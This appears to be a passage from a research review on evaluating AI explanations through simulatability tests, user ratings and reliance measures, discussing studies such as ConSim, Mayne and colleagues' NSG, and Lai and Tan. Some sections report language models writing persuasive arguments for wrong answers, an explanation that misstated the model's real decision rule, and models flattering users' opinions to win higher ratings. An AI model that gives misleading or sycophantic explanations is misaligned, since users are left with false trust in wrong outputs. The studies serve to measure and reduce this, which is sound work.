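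To test whether this design could be fooled, Pruthi and colleagues included a trivial explanation that marked the first tenth of a review if the output was positive and the second tenth if it was negative. A simulator given these marks during the test could predict every output correctly. But a BERT student trained on them with the attention penalty predicted only 82.8% of outputs correctly, compared with 91.5% for a student trained without explanations. The teacher's own attention weights helped most (93.9%), while LIME made almost no difference (91.3%). LIME had scored highest on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness for the same teacher, perhaps because it learns from altered texts similar to those the measures use.

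Some of the gains had little to do with which words were highlighted. With 4,000 training reviews, attention highlights raised an LSTM student's accuracy from 71.1% to 78.1%, but random highlights raised it to 75.8%. Having to mark words at all may have improved the student's training. If the only baseline had been a student trained without explanations, all seven points would have seemed to come from the choice of words, but attention highlights beat random ones by just 2.3 points.

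Pruthi and colleagues also ran the experiment with 30 crowd workers. Each worker studied 40 reviews with explanations of the teacher's outputs, then predicted the outputs for 20 more reviews without explanations. As in Hase and Bansal's study, half of the teacher's outputs in the test were wrong. The workers predicted correctly 68% of the time after seeing LIME, 69% after attention and 75% after random highlights. Accuracy varied too much between workers for these results to be evidence in favour of random highlights, but they don't support the ranking from the student models either.

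The student models and the workers used the highlights very differently. A penalty on attention changes a student model's parameters over thousands of examples, while a person reads a few dozen reviews and tries to spot a pattern. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) points out that Pruthi and colleagues did not try to reproduce the conditions of a human study, and recommends giving the substitute the information a participant would see.

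### Reading about a classifier's concepts

Large language models can read an explanation in a prompt, so the test is closer to what people do. *ConSim* (2025) uses this approach to evaluate concept explanations, which describe a classifier through patterns in its internal computation and label each pattern with typical words. For a classifier that sorts biographies by occupation, a concept that supports the prediction "dentist" might have the label "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth".

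The simulator reads a description of the task and the most important concepts for each class. In the fuller versions, it also reads 20 texts with the classifier's outputs, sometimes with the concepts behind each output. It then predicts the outputs for 20 new texts. The researchers choose the 40 texts so that the classifier is wrong on half of them. Two baselines leave out the concepts.

A capable simulator could ignore the examples and concepts and sort the biographies itself. Some versions of the test therefore replace the occupations with names like "Class_0" and "Class_1", so the simulator has to infer what each class means from the examples and concepts. In the original experiments, the methods for finding concepts ranked in much the same order across datasets, classifiers and simulators. Two of the methods did worse than giving no explanation.

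### Predicting 18 language models

Gains from different tests are hard to compare because a predictor that is already accurate has little room to improve. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, by Harry Mayne and colleagues, therefore divides the gain by the largest gain possible, which gives the normalised simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

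If explanations raise accuracy from 0.60 to 0.70, the NSG is 0.10/0.40 = 0.25, so the explanations removed a quarter of the errors. An improvement from 0.90 to 0.925 also gives 0.25, although it adds only one correct prediction in every 40. A negative NSG means the explanations made predictions less accurate.

Mayne and colleagues turned records from seven datasets into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon resign. One dataset consisted of moral dilemmas about a vehicle that must hit one of two groups. Eighteen language models answered the questions and explained their answers. Five models, four of them among the 18, then predicted how each of the 18 would answer a similar question, first without the explanation and then with it. In the other six datasets, the similar question came from another real record that differed in at most two features,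 such as a patient in a different age group. The study used 7,000 pairs of questions.

Explanations helped for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or an NSG of 11% to 37%. The table shows five of these models.

| Model explaining itself | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain (points) | NSG | All five predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 | 11.0% | 15.1% |
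| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 10.1 | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 9.6 | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 7.4 | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 8.1 | 28.4% | 7.8% |

NSG varied widely by topic. It was 42.8% for questions about diabetes but 6.0% for the moral dilemmas, where several small models' explanations made predictions worse.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five predictors are wrong after reading it, which happened in roughly 5% to 15% of cases. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the vehicle continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the two groups changed places, it swerved into the men. That explanation was highly misleading, but the count also includes cases that the predictors would have got wrong without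 any explanation, so the share of explanations that actually misled them is probably lower.

### Would another model's explanation do as well?

An explanation might help simply because it contains sensible remarks about heart disease. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer. Self-explanations did better in every family, but by small margins. For the GPT-5 models, NSG was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. The difference was smallest for Gemma 3, at 35.0% and 33.2%.

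Explanations from a model with no access to the one it was explaining therefore produced around nine-tenths of the normalised gain. Mayne and colleagues attribute the rest to privileged self-knowledge. That is possible, but a model wouldn't need to observe its own computation to have this advantage. If it generally treats age as the main risk for heart disease, it will tend to mention age in its explanations and change its answer when age changes. Another model may give the same answer but weigh the symptoms differently.

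The results are good evidence that the explanations contain information about the models' later answers, but much weaker evidence that people would extract it, because no person made any of the predictions. The gain also depended on the predictor. Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate, improved by 4.8 points, while Qwen3-32B improved by 11.9.

One cause of this difference is that the predictors overestimated how often answers would change. When an answer stayed the same, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 38.8% of the time without an explanation and 20.4% with one. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 17.2% and 11.8%. Part of the gain therefore came from reducing a bias that people may not share, since Hong and Roth's students usually expected the answer to stay the same when a question barely changed.

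### Simulators that ignore the explanation

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) repeated and extended the *ConSim* experiments and found that explanations helped much less. It tested concepts, word highlights and free-text explanations on six text classification datasets. For three of the four simulators, concepts generally raised accuracy by one to three points when the class names were visible. Free-text explanations gave no reliable gain. The fourth simulator, Llama 3.1 8B, usually did worse with explanations.

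The likely reason is that the simulators were doing the classification themselves. Given only the task description and the class names, all four chose the correct sentiment for more than 90% of IMDb film reviews. They matched the classifier's outputs only about half the time, because the classifier was wrong on half of these reviews. Telling a simulator to reproduce the classifier's output, even when the simulator disagreed with it, generally lowered the simulator's score.

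The quality of the explanation also seemed to matter little. For a classifier of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described "dentist" with words about teeth and dental qualifications. Another gave words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against "dentist". Simulators scored an average of 0.712 with both. Poché and colleagues note that such results don't prove simulators never used the explanations. The gains from explanations were clearest for emotions that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance, where a simulator can't rely on prior knowledge alone.

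Hiding the class names, as *ConSim* does, creates a different problem, because an explanation can then score well just by revealing them. Poché and colleagues tested this with a baseline called classes-as-concepts, in which each class's only concept is its own name. With visible names, the explanation for "surgeon" is just "surgeon", and the baseline changed accuracy by only 0.002 on average. With hidden names, the same explanation reveals that "Class_0" means surgeons. The baseline then scored 0.138 above no explanation and 0.022 above the best real explanation method, although it contains nothing about how the classifier decides who is a surgeon. Removing the class names from explanations wouldn't fully solve this, because a concept such as "operating theatre" would also reveal the class.

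Poché and colleagues recommend including a baseline of this kind and oversampling the classifier's errors. They also advise choosing unfamiliar or difficult tasks, using several capable simulators, reporting each simulator's results separately, and running enough repetitions for a stable estimate of the effect size. Their simulators had at most about 15 billion parameters and did not use extended reasoning, so larger ones might make better use of explanations.

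### Why the gains differ

Normalisation doesn't explain why Poché and colleagues found smaller gains than Mayne and colleagues. Average accuracy in the newer *ConSim* tests was around 0.65, so a gain of one to three percentage points is an NSG of only about 3% to 9%.

The tasks are a more likely cause. A simulator can read the sentiment of a film review directly, but it can't be sure from a few facts about an employee whether that person will resign. In Mayne and colleagues' datasets with known outcomes, the models' own answers were correct only about 58% of the time. An explanation of which facts a model gave weight to is more useful when the right answer is unclear.

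Mayne and colleagues asked about a case close to the one the model had just explained, whereas a simulator in *ConSim* has to apply what it learned to 20 new texts that may have little in common with the examples. NSG fell when Mayne and colleagues allowed the neighbouring cases to differ in up to three or five features.

The two studies also used different kinds of explanation. A language model's account of its own answer can state a criterion in a full sentence, while a concept label is a short list of words that someone has to interpret. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. A useful experiment would give Poché and colleagues' simulators slightly edited versions of reviews they had already seen explained.

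### Highlights in sentences, and reasoning text

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) held the task constant and varied the explanation. Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5 mini then predicted their answers to another question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer. For some explanations, the researchers scored parts of the passage by their influence on the answer and put the highest-scoring part into a sentence such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The small models generated other explanations themselves. The table shows how many percentage points the explanations added to the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer.

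| Explanation | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential word or phrase | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Sentence with its most influential words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Influential parts, reworded by GPT-4o mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Justification after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Reasoning text before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

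Quoting a whole sentence from the passage made the influential parts more useful, but smoother wording did not. Reasoning text helped most, and did so again when DeepSeek-R1 made the predictions. Mayne and colleagues had found explanations written for users more useful than reasoning text, so the best format evidently depends on the task.

Much of the benefit of reasoning text came from the information it contained about the passage. In one case, the reasoning text included the fact that the passage never mentions an Office of Eastern Medicine, only a Western one. The next question asked when the Eastern office was founded. GPT-5 mini had first predicted a date, but after seeing the reasoning text it correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. A careful reader of the passage could have worked this out without the explanation. Hong and Roth also used Llama's reasoning text to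 predict the other two models' answers, and the gain was still 18.2 points on average, about three-quarters of the gain for Llama.

### Checking a substitute against people

Before trusting a language model as a substitute for participants, an evaluator should give it the same instructions and information that participants would see. The evaluator should also test it with no explanation, a random explanation, one that only reveals the answer, and one from an unrelated model. If the substitute predicts the explained model's outputs as well in any of these conditions as it does with the explanation under test, its performance isn't evidence that the explanation conveyed something specific to that model. The evaluator should also compare the substitute's predictions with the correct labels. If they match the labels much more often than they match the explained model's outputs, the substitute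 is probably solving the task itself.

A substitute can pass all these checks and still learn from explanations differently than people do, so the evaluator also needs a calibration sample. People from the intended group of users predict the outputs for a random subset of the same cases, with each kind of explanation and without any. The evaluator then compares how much each explanation improves their predictions with how much it improves the substitute's. Suppose the substitute gains 12 points from explanation A and 4 from explanation B, while people gain 2 and 5. The substitute and the people might still agree on most individual cases, but an evaluator who relied on the substitute would choose A, which helps people less than B.

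A small calibration sample can reveal only large mismatches between people and the model that stands in for them. If people are right about 70% of the time, estimating the difference between two explanation methods to within five points takes roughly 650 independent predictions per method, and more when each person makes many predictions. If the sample is too small for that, or the gains clearly differ, the substitute is still useful for testing prompts and finding leaks before a human study, but any reported gain is a result about the named predictor, not about users. A newer predictor has to be calibrated again, since the stronger predictors in Mayne and colleagues' study gained less than half as much as the weaker ones from the same kind of explanations.

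## Asking people what they think of an explanation

Prediction tests measure what people can do with an explanation, but not whether they find it clear, would prefer a different one, or would choose to read it at all. Researchers learn this by asking people. Many studies rely on ratings because they are easy to collect, but it is easy to infer too much from them.

### Six things to ask about

Researchers commonly ask about clarity, satisfaction, perceived understanding, trust, mental effort and preference. The best-known satisfaction scale comes from *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018), which defines satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. The table quotes the scale's statements as worded in *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026). Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published the trust scale in 2000. Sandra Hart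 and Lowell Staveland published the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), used for mental effort, in 1988. Clarity and preference have no comparable standard, so the table gives typical wordings for those two.

| Rating | Instrument | Sample item | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Single question | "How clear is this explanation?" | 1 to 7 |
| Satisfaction | Explanation Satisfaction Scale, 8 statements | "The explanations of how the trained model works contain sufficient details" | 5 points, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" |
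| Perceived understanding | First statement of the same scale | "Based on the explanations, I understand how the trained model works" | As above |
| Trust | Trust between People and Automation scale, 12 statements | "I am confident in the AI" | 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely") |
| Mental effort | NASA-TLX, 6 questions | "How mentally demanding was the task?" | "Very low" to "very high" |
| Preference | Direct comparison | "Which explanation is better?" | −2 (first much better) to +2 (second much better) |

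Hoffman and colleagues distinguish users' satisfaction with an explanation from its "goodness", which includes clarity and precision. Before anyone uses the system, judges who did not build it can assess goodness with a checklist. To measure satisfaction, researchers have to ask users who have worked with the system.

### How well researchers have tested the scales

There is little evidence for the satisfaction scale. Thirty-five people at a meeting of explainable AI researchers judged whether each of nine draft statements was essential, useful or unnecessary, and Hoffman and colleagues dropped one that many found confusing. They report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86 out of a maximum of 1, which means that answers to the different statements were consistent with each other. Eight volunteers then rated good explanations and deliberately poor ones of devices such as cruise control. The good explanations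 averaged 42.75 and the poor ones 30.00.

The difference is large and in the right direction, but with eight people it did not reach the usual 5% significance level (p < 0.08). The printed F value of 0.455 also doesn't fit the p value, though 4.55 would. Eight statements with five points each allow a maximum score of 40, so the volunteers must have used a longer version or a different way of scoring. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that the scale is valid, but this test isn't enough to support that conclusion.

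The trust scale has been tested much more thoroughly. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, showed 1,485 people two videos each, one of an AI system that worked and one of a system that failed. The systems were a chatbot and a self-driving car, and the failing chatbot's output included, for example, the claim that 50 is bigger than 5,000. People's answers fitted poorly with Jian and colleagues' model, which treats trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale. A model with trust and distrust as two separate factors fitted better, although it still missed one of the researchers' criteria. Trust and distrust correlated at −0.70, so people who trusted a system more usually distrusted it less.

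Evaluators should therefore average the seven trust statements and the five distrust statements separately. But the experiment concerned whole systems, so we don't know how well the scale detects a difference between two explanations of the same output. *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (2024) provides a newer questionnaire that separates trust based on a system's competence from trust based on feelings towards it, which may be useful for chatbots.

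Hart and Staveland developed the NASA-TLX through experiments on tasks ranging from simple laboratory exercises to simulated flight. It measures the workload of a task as a whole, so to find out how much effort an explanation adds or saves, researchers need a group that does the same task without the explanation.

### Several ratings, one impression

When people rate several qualities of an explanation, their ratings can be strongly correlated. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), 166 participants compared highlighted words with explanations in sentences for identifying fake reviews. They found the sentences more satisfying, by an average of 1.33 on a scale from −2 to +2. But their answers about satisfaction and understandability correlated at about 0.99, and their answers about trust and help with the decision overlapped strongly with both. The paper attributes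 this to a halo effect, in which a general impression determines the answers to every question. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) also found that ratings of completeness, consistency and trust correlated with satisfaction.

A halo effect makes some common analyses hard to interpret. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that explanations written by a language model raised perceived understanding and perceived trust, and that the gain in understanding statistically accounted for some of the gain in trust. People may have trusted the system more because they understood it better, or they may have liked the explanations and so given higher ratings on both questions.

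### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude that researchers have to ask about, while reliance is behaviour they can observe. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) warns that researchers often use one to measure the other. A lawyer may trust a model and still check every clause because a mistake would be expensive. A moderator with 500 comments to get through may save time by accepting labels from a model they don't trust.

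For numerical judgements, a common measure of reliance is weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone estimates that 50% of a film's reviews are positive, a model advises 70%, and the person changes the estimate to 65%. The weight they gave the advice is the 15-point change divided by the 20-point gap, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. For yes-or-no judgements, researchers can count how often people switch to the model's answer. Neither measure distinguishes good advice from bad, so researchers have to calculate each one separately for right and wrong outputs.

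The survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) found several studies in which questionnaires and behaviour gave different results. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2020 that ratings did not predict how well people made decisions. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) argues that an explanation should raise trust only where the system deserves it, so a successful explanation of a wrong output would lower trust.

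### Perceived and tested understanding

People's ratings of their own understanding can also differ from what they know, as expected from the illusion of explanatory depth, and the gap can go in either direction. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, describes a case where explanations of a transparent model improved tested understanding but had no significant effect on perceived understanding.

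Testing understanding requires questions whose right answers the researchers know. Take the earlier classifier that decides entirely by whether a review contains "cinema". After participants have studied some explained outputs, a short test could include:

- Deleting which word would change the output for "A dreary evening at the cinema": "dreary", "evening", "cinema" or none of them? (Answer: "cinema")
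- Which reviews does the classifier get wrong: long ones, sarcastic ones, favourable ones without the word "cinema", or ones that mention actors? (Answer: favourable ones without "cinema")
- What is wrong with this description: "The classifier weighs the praise in a review against the criticism"? (Answer: it responds to only one word)

Guessing gives 25% accuracy on the first two questions, and the baseline is again a group that sees no explanations. If participants rate their understanding just before the test, researchers can also see whether the explanations made them overconfident.

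A rating question can have a right answer if the researchers control what the system can do. In *The Illusion of Competence* (2024), participants rated whether an AI that answers questions about images "correctly recognizes colors", shapes and materials. If researchers gave such a system only black-and-white images, anyone who agreed that it recognises colours would be wrong.

Hoffman and colleagues list other methods. In one, people say what is right and wrong in a proposed explanation, then compare their answers with an expert's. Researchers can also break the expert's account into separate claims and count how many a participant mentions. Someone who gives three of the six claims in an account of cruise control would score 50% for completeness. Hoffman and colleagues recommend using more than one method, because in an earlier study the people who drew better diagrams of a system were no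 better at predicting its behaviour.

### How far an argument moves a rating

Even people's ratings of everyday common sense change when they read an argument written by a language model. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2026) used 100 multiple-choice questions, half about social situations (Social IQa) and half about general knowledge (CommonsenseQA), with the correct answer and one wrong answer to each. People rated each answer as impossible (1), technically possible (2), plausible (3), likely (4) or very likely (5). Each answer appeared with an argument for it, an argument against it, or both, all written by GPT-4o. Five people rated each answer in each condition, for a total of 3,000 judgements. Another 1,000 judgements, made without any argument, came from an earlier study by the same group.

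One question was where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer was "bedroom". The argument for it was that a bedroom is private. The argument against it was that many people share theirs. Neither adds a fact about the person in the question, yet arguments like these changed the average ratings considerably:

| Answers | No argument | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
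|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social IQa, correct | 4.11 | −0.26 | −1.39 | −0.75 |
| Social IQa, wrong | 2.34 | +0.47 | −0.49 | +0.05 |
| CommonsenseQA, correct | 4.35 | −0.44 | −1.08 | −0.65 |
| CommonsenseQA, wrong | 2.41 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −0.17 |

Arguments in favour of an answer made wrong answers seem almost half a point more plausible, but made correct answers seem less plausible. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious answer is "plausible", readers infer that it is only plausible. Across both kinds of answer, the effects almost cancelled out (+0.10 and 0.00), so an evaluator who looked only at the overall average would have missed them.

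The ratings without arguments came from an earlier round of data collection, so differences between the raters may explain some of the smaller shifts. The comparison between supporting and opposing arguments does not have this problem. The same answers scored 0.6 to 1.1 points higher with a supporting argument than with an opposing one, so the arguments clearly had an effect.

### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

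Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, told language models to argue for a wrong answer, the second-best one, to each of 500 common-sense questions. Crowd workers gave the answer 1, 3 or 5 points for how convincing it was, before and after reading the explanation. The average rating rose from 2.96 to 3.53 for explanations by GPT-4, from 3.74 to 3.84 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 3.66 to 3.72 for Claude. All three increases were statistically significant, but only the increase for GPT-4 was large enough to matter much.

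The ratings before the explanation should have been similar for all three models, since workers had not yet read anything the models wrote. They differed by up to 0.78, more than any explanation raised them, so the raters probably differed and the study is a poor basis for ranking the models. Some of the "wrong" answers were also defensible. One question asked what the government sometimes has too much of, and the models had to argue for "trouble". Workers gave GPT-4's explanations 4.68 out of 5 for factual correctness, but an explanation can consist mostly of true statements and still support the wrong answer by leaving out the evidence against it.

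A more recent study, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), used answers that were much harder to verify. It gave high-school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers by DeepSeek-R1. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The five groups had 25 people each. Those who saw an explanation also said whether it had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer.

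| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Explanations rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the reasoning text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

People rated the one-sided argument most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer. But a different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote that argument after R1 had answered, whereas R1 produced the reasoning text while working towards its answer. The group that gave the highest ratings also accepted the most wrong answers.

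In Palod and colleagues' study, people accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones with either the two-sided explanation or the summary, though the summary made less difference. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that only the two-sided explanation helped with both. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so even the fall in wrong answers accepted, from 54.2% to 46.9%, could easily be chance. The two-sided format is promising but needs a larger study.

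Among people who saw the full reasoning text, those who rated it helpful accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly, while those who rated it unhelpful accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. With two-sided explanations, people judged more accurately when they found the explanation helpful (64.0%) than when they found it unhelpful (50.9%). Higher helpfulness ratings therefore don't consistently go with more accurate judgments. Participants also rated helpfulness after judging the answer, so some may have called an explanation helpful because they had already decided that the answer was right.

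### What ratings are good for

Ratings are still useful. If readers can't follow an explanation, or it concerns the wrong review, a dozen people will notice within minutes, so a long experiment would be pointless. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) cites an experiment in which more complex explanations lowered satisfaction, which can help designers. Low ratings are also a sign that people may ignore an explanation, even an accurate one.

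*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) cites a review which concludes that satisfaction with an explanation is a more useful measure when the raters are experts in the subject, since lay people's satisfaction may not reflect the explanation's quality.

But a rating measures the reader's response, which can be raised by things other than quality, such as fluent writing or technical terms that add no information. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that people may accept an explanation more readily when it fits what they already believe, and that language models tend to agree with their users. A model that learns someone's opinion and tailors its explanation to it could get a higher rating without giving a better explanation.

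### Working rules

1. Collect ratings before and after revealing the correct answer. Suppose explanations of wrong outputs average 4.2 out of 5 before and 2.5 after, while those of right outputs stay at about 4.3. The first ratings then mostly reflected belief in the answer. If ratings of the wrong outputs stay high, look at the explanations, because some may have been open about their weak points and deserve it.
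2. Include deliberately bad explanations. Useful ones are an explanation of a different review, a fluent one that only restates the output, and one with a factual error. If raters score these about as high as the real explanations, their ratings can't establish that the real ones are good.
3. Recruit raters who can judge the content, and check that they can by having them answer some of the questions without help. Lay people can rate whether a medical explanation is readable, but doctors have to rate whether it is sound.
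4. Pair each rating with a behavioural measure from the same people: perceived understanding with a test, trust with how often they accept right and wrong outputs, mental effort with time taken, and preference with which explanation they open when they have a choice.

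## Testing whether explanations improve decisions

People can find an explanation convincing, or use it to predict a model's next output, without making better decisions. To show that explanations improve decisions, evaluators therefore have to record the decisions people make. In the usual experiment, people work through a series of cases with a model's advice, and researchers compare their answers with the correct ones.

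### The procedure

A standard version has five steps:

1. Pick a task with known answers on which a model's advice could help people.
2. Show each case without advice and record the participant's first answer.
3. Show the model's advice and its confidence in that advice.
4. Show half of the participants an explanation as well.
5. Record everyone's final answer, then compare the two groups separately on cases where the advice was right and cases where it was wrong.

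The comparison group sees the model's confidence because a percentage next to the advice is the simplest help a developer could offer. If explanations do no better than that, there is little reason to display them. But confidence is only useful if the model is right more often when it is more confident. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues showed their comparison groups the model's confidence, but later found that it did not correlate with the model's accuracy, so their explanations were compared against a weaker baseline than intended.

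The first answer shows what the person would have decided alone, but asking for it changes the task. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, warn that people may stick to an answer they have already given, so the experiment could underestimate how much they would follow advice in ordinary use. Researchers could also ask for an answer between steps 3 and 4, to separate the effect of the advice from that of the explanation. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues think three answers per case are too many and people rarely change their minds by the third. With two randomly assigned groups, the extra answer isn't essential, because the groups differ only in whether they saw the explanation.

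### Why few datasets are suitable

Only 4 of the 53 English datasets that Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues screened met all their requirements. The table shows how many remained after each step:

| Requirement | Datasets left |
|---|---|
| Real application and realistic inputs | 30 |
| Laborious or difficult for people | 17 |
| More than a low risk of harm | 6 |
| Text of usable quality | 4 |

One of the most popular datasets in research on explanations failed the first requirement because it asks questions that nobody needs a model to answer, such as what a waiter does at the end of a meal. For the second, the researchers counted a task as laborious if its texts averaged more than 272 words, about a minute's reading. This measure is rough because a short maths problem can be hard, and a keyword search may find the answer in a long contract.

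The risk requirement matters most for studies of trust, since people with nothing to lose don't need to trust anyone. A study that only measures whether people follow good advice could use any of the 17 datasets. Two of the six riskier datasets failed on quality. In a sample of 100 items from one of them, the researchers found only 38 acceptable. In the rest, processing had often cut sentences short or damaged the grammar. The remaining four datasets concern clinical trials, scientific claims, confidentiality agreements and Indian court cases.

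Another difficulty is that these tasks are for specialists. Experts predicted the outcomes of the Indian cases with 93.9% accuracy, while the researchers' model scored about 78 out of 100. A model so much weaker than an expert can hardly improve the expert's decisions when time is unlimited. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues therefore recommend a time limit, so that the experiment tests whether advice helps experts make good decisions quickly.

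### Right and wrong changes of mind

The simplest measure of overreliance is how often people's final answers match the model's when the model is wrong. This counts people as overreliant even if they would have made the same mistake alone. Schemmer and colleagues use the first answer to solve this problem, and count only the cases in which the person and the model initially disagreed:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers followed by right advice

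relative self-reliance = right first answers kept after wrong advice / all right first answers followed by wrong advice

Suppose each of two groups has 40 cases in which the person was wrong and the model right, and 15 in which the person was right and the model wrong.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Person wrong, model right (40 cases) | 24 corrected | 32 corrected |
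| Relative AI reliance | 60% | 80% |
| Person right, model wrong (15 cases) | 9 kept | 5 kept |
| Relative self-reliance | 60% | 33% |
| Correct final answers (55 cases) | 33 | 37 |

With explanations, correct answers rose from 33 to 37, but people rejected wrong advice only 33% of the time, down from 60%. The explanations made people accept more advice, both right and wrong, which raised the total only because most of the advice in these cases was right. If the advice had been right in 20 of the 55 disagreements and wrong in 35, the same percentages would have given 33 correct answers without explanations and about 28 with them.

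One of the two mistakes may also do more harm than the other. With explanations, people ignored right advice in 8 cases instead of 16, but accepted wrong advice in 10 instead of 6. If accepting wrong advice does more than twice as much harm as ignoring right advice, the explanations made the decisions worse overall, even though people gave four more correct answers.

Other researchers define appropriate reliance differently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of reliance measures, describes three main views and finds little research on whether any of them is valid across domains. Suppose someone starts with a wrong answer, gets wrong advice, and ends with the right answer. This is appropriate reliance under one view and "beneficial under-reliance" under another, while Schemmer and colleagues leave such cases out of their measure. Researchers should therefore publish the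 number of cases for each combination of first answer, advice and final answer, so that others can calculate whichever measure they prefer.

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld questioned in 2023 whether accepting wrong advice is always a mistake. If a model is known to be more accurate than the person, following its advice can be a sensible policy even though the model will sometimes be wrong. Measures that score each decision separately count every such error as overreliance. These measures suit tests of whether explanations help people spot bad advice, but they are a harsh standard for someone who had no way to spot it.

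### When a team beats both of its members

A person and a model achieve complementary performance if they do better together than either does alone. To check for it, we also need the cases where the two agreed from the start. Suppose the example has 45 such cases, that the shared answer was right in 35 of them, and that nobody changed an answer that matched the model's. Then, out of 100 cases, the person alone gets 50 right and the model alone gets 75. The team gets 68 right without explanations and 72 with them, so the explanations help, but the team still does worse than the model alone.

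Schemmer and colleagues give the condition for beating the model. Provided that nothing changes where the two already agree, the right answers that people keep in spite of wrong advice must outnumber the right pieces of advice they ignore:

self-reliance × cases with wrong advice > (1 − AI reliance) × cases with right advice

With explanations, the inequality becomes 5 > 8, which is false. If the explanations had raised corrections to 32 and left resistance at 9, the inequality would have been 9 > 8, and the team would have got 76 cases right. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only when a team performs better than either member alone, which is stricter than the usual sense, in which people accept right advice and reject wrong advice case by case.

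Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed eight earlier experiments with explanations, on tasks such as predicting income or house prices. They found complementary performance in none of them, because the model alone would have done better than the team each time. In the income study, for example, people scored 65%, the model 75% and the team 73%. When a model is much better than the people it advises, they can add little, so any explanation that persuades them to follow the model will seem to improve their decisions.

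### Deceptive hotel reviews

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) had crowd workers judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each condition had 80 people, who each judged 20 reviews. The model was a linear support vector machine, a simple classifier that adds up a weight for each word. A heatmap shaded the ten words with the largest weights.

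| What participants saw with the review | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The model's label | 61.9% |
| Label and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Label and heatmap | 72.5% |
| Label and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |
| *Model alone* | *87.0%* |

Adding the heatmap to the label raised people's accuracy by 10.6 points, but they did slightly better with a plain statement of the model's accuracy. People needed hardly any judgement about when the model was right to achieve the heatmap's gain. Participants with the heatmap followed the model 78.7% of the time. Someone who followed an 87% accurate model that often, at random, would be right about 71% of the time, close to the 72.5% that Lai and Tan measured. Even a heatmap of random words led people to follow the model 73.4% of the time, more than the label alone did.

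The reanalysis in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) supports this interpretation. It separates the performance people lose by following a model too often or too rarely from what they lose by following it on the wrong cases. The first loss was similar with the heatmap and the accuracy statement, but the second was smaller with the accuracy statement, so the statement was better than the heatmap at helping people decide when to follow the model.

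Some participants did learn from the highlights. One noticed that "my" and "I" were common in a deceptive training example and looked for them in later reviews. Lai and Tan think the highlights might not have helped at all without the training examples.

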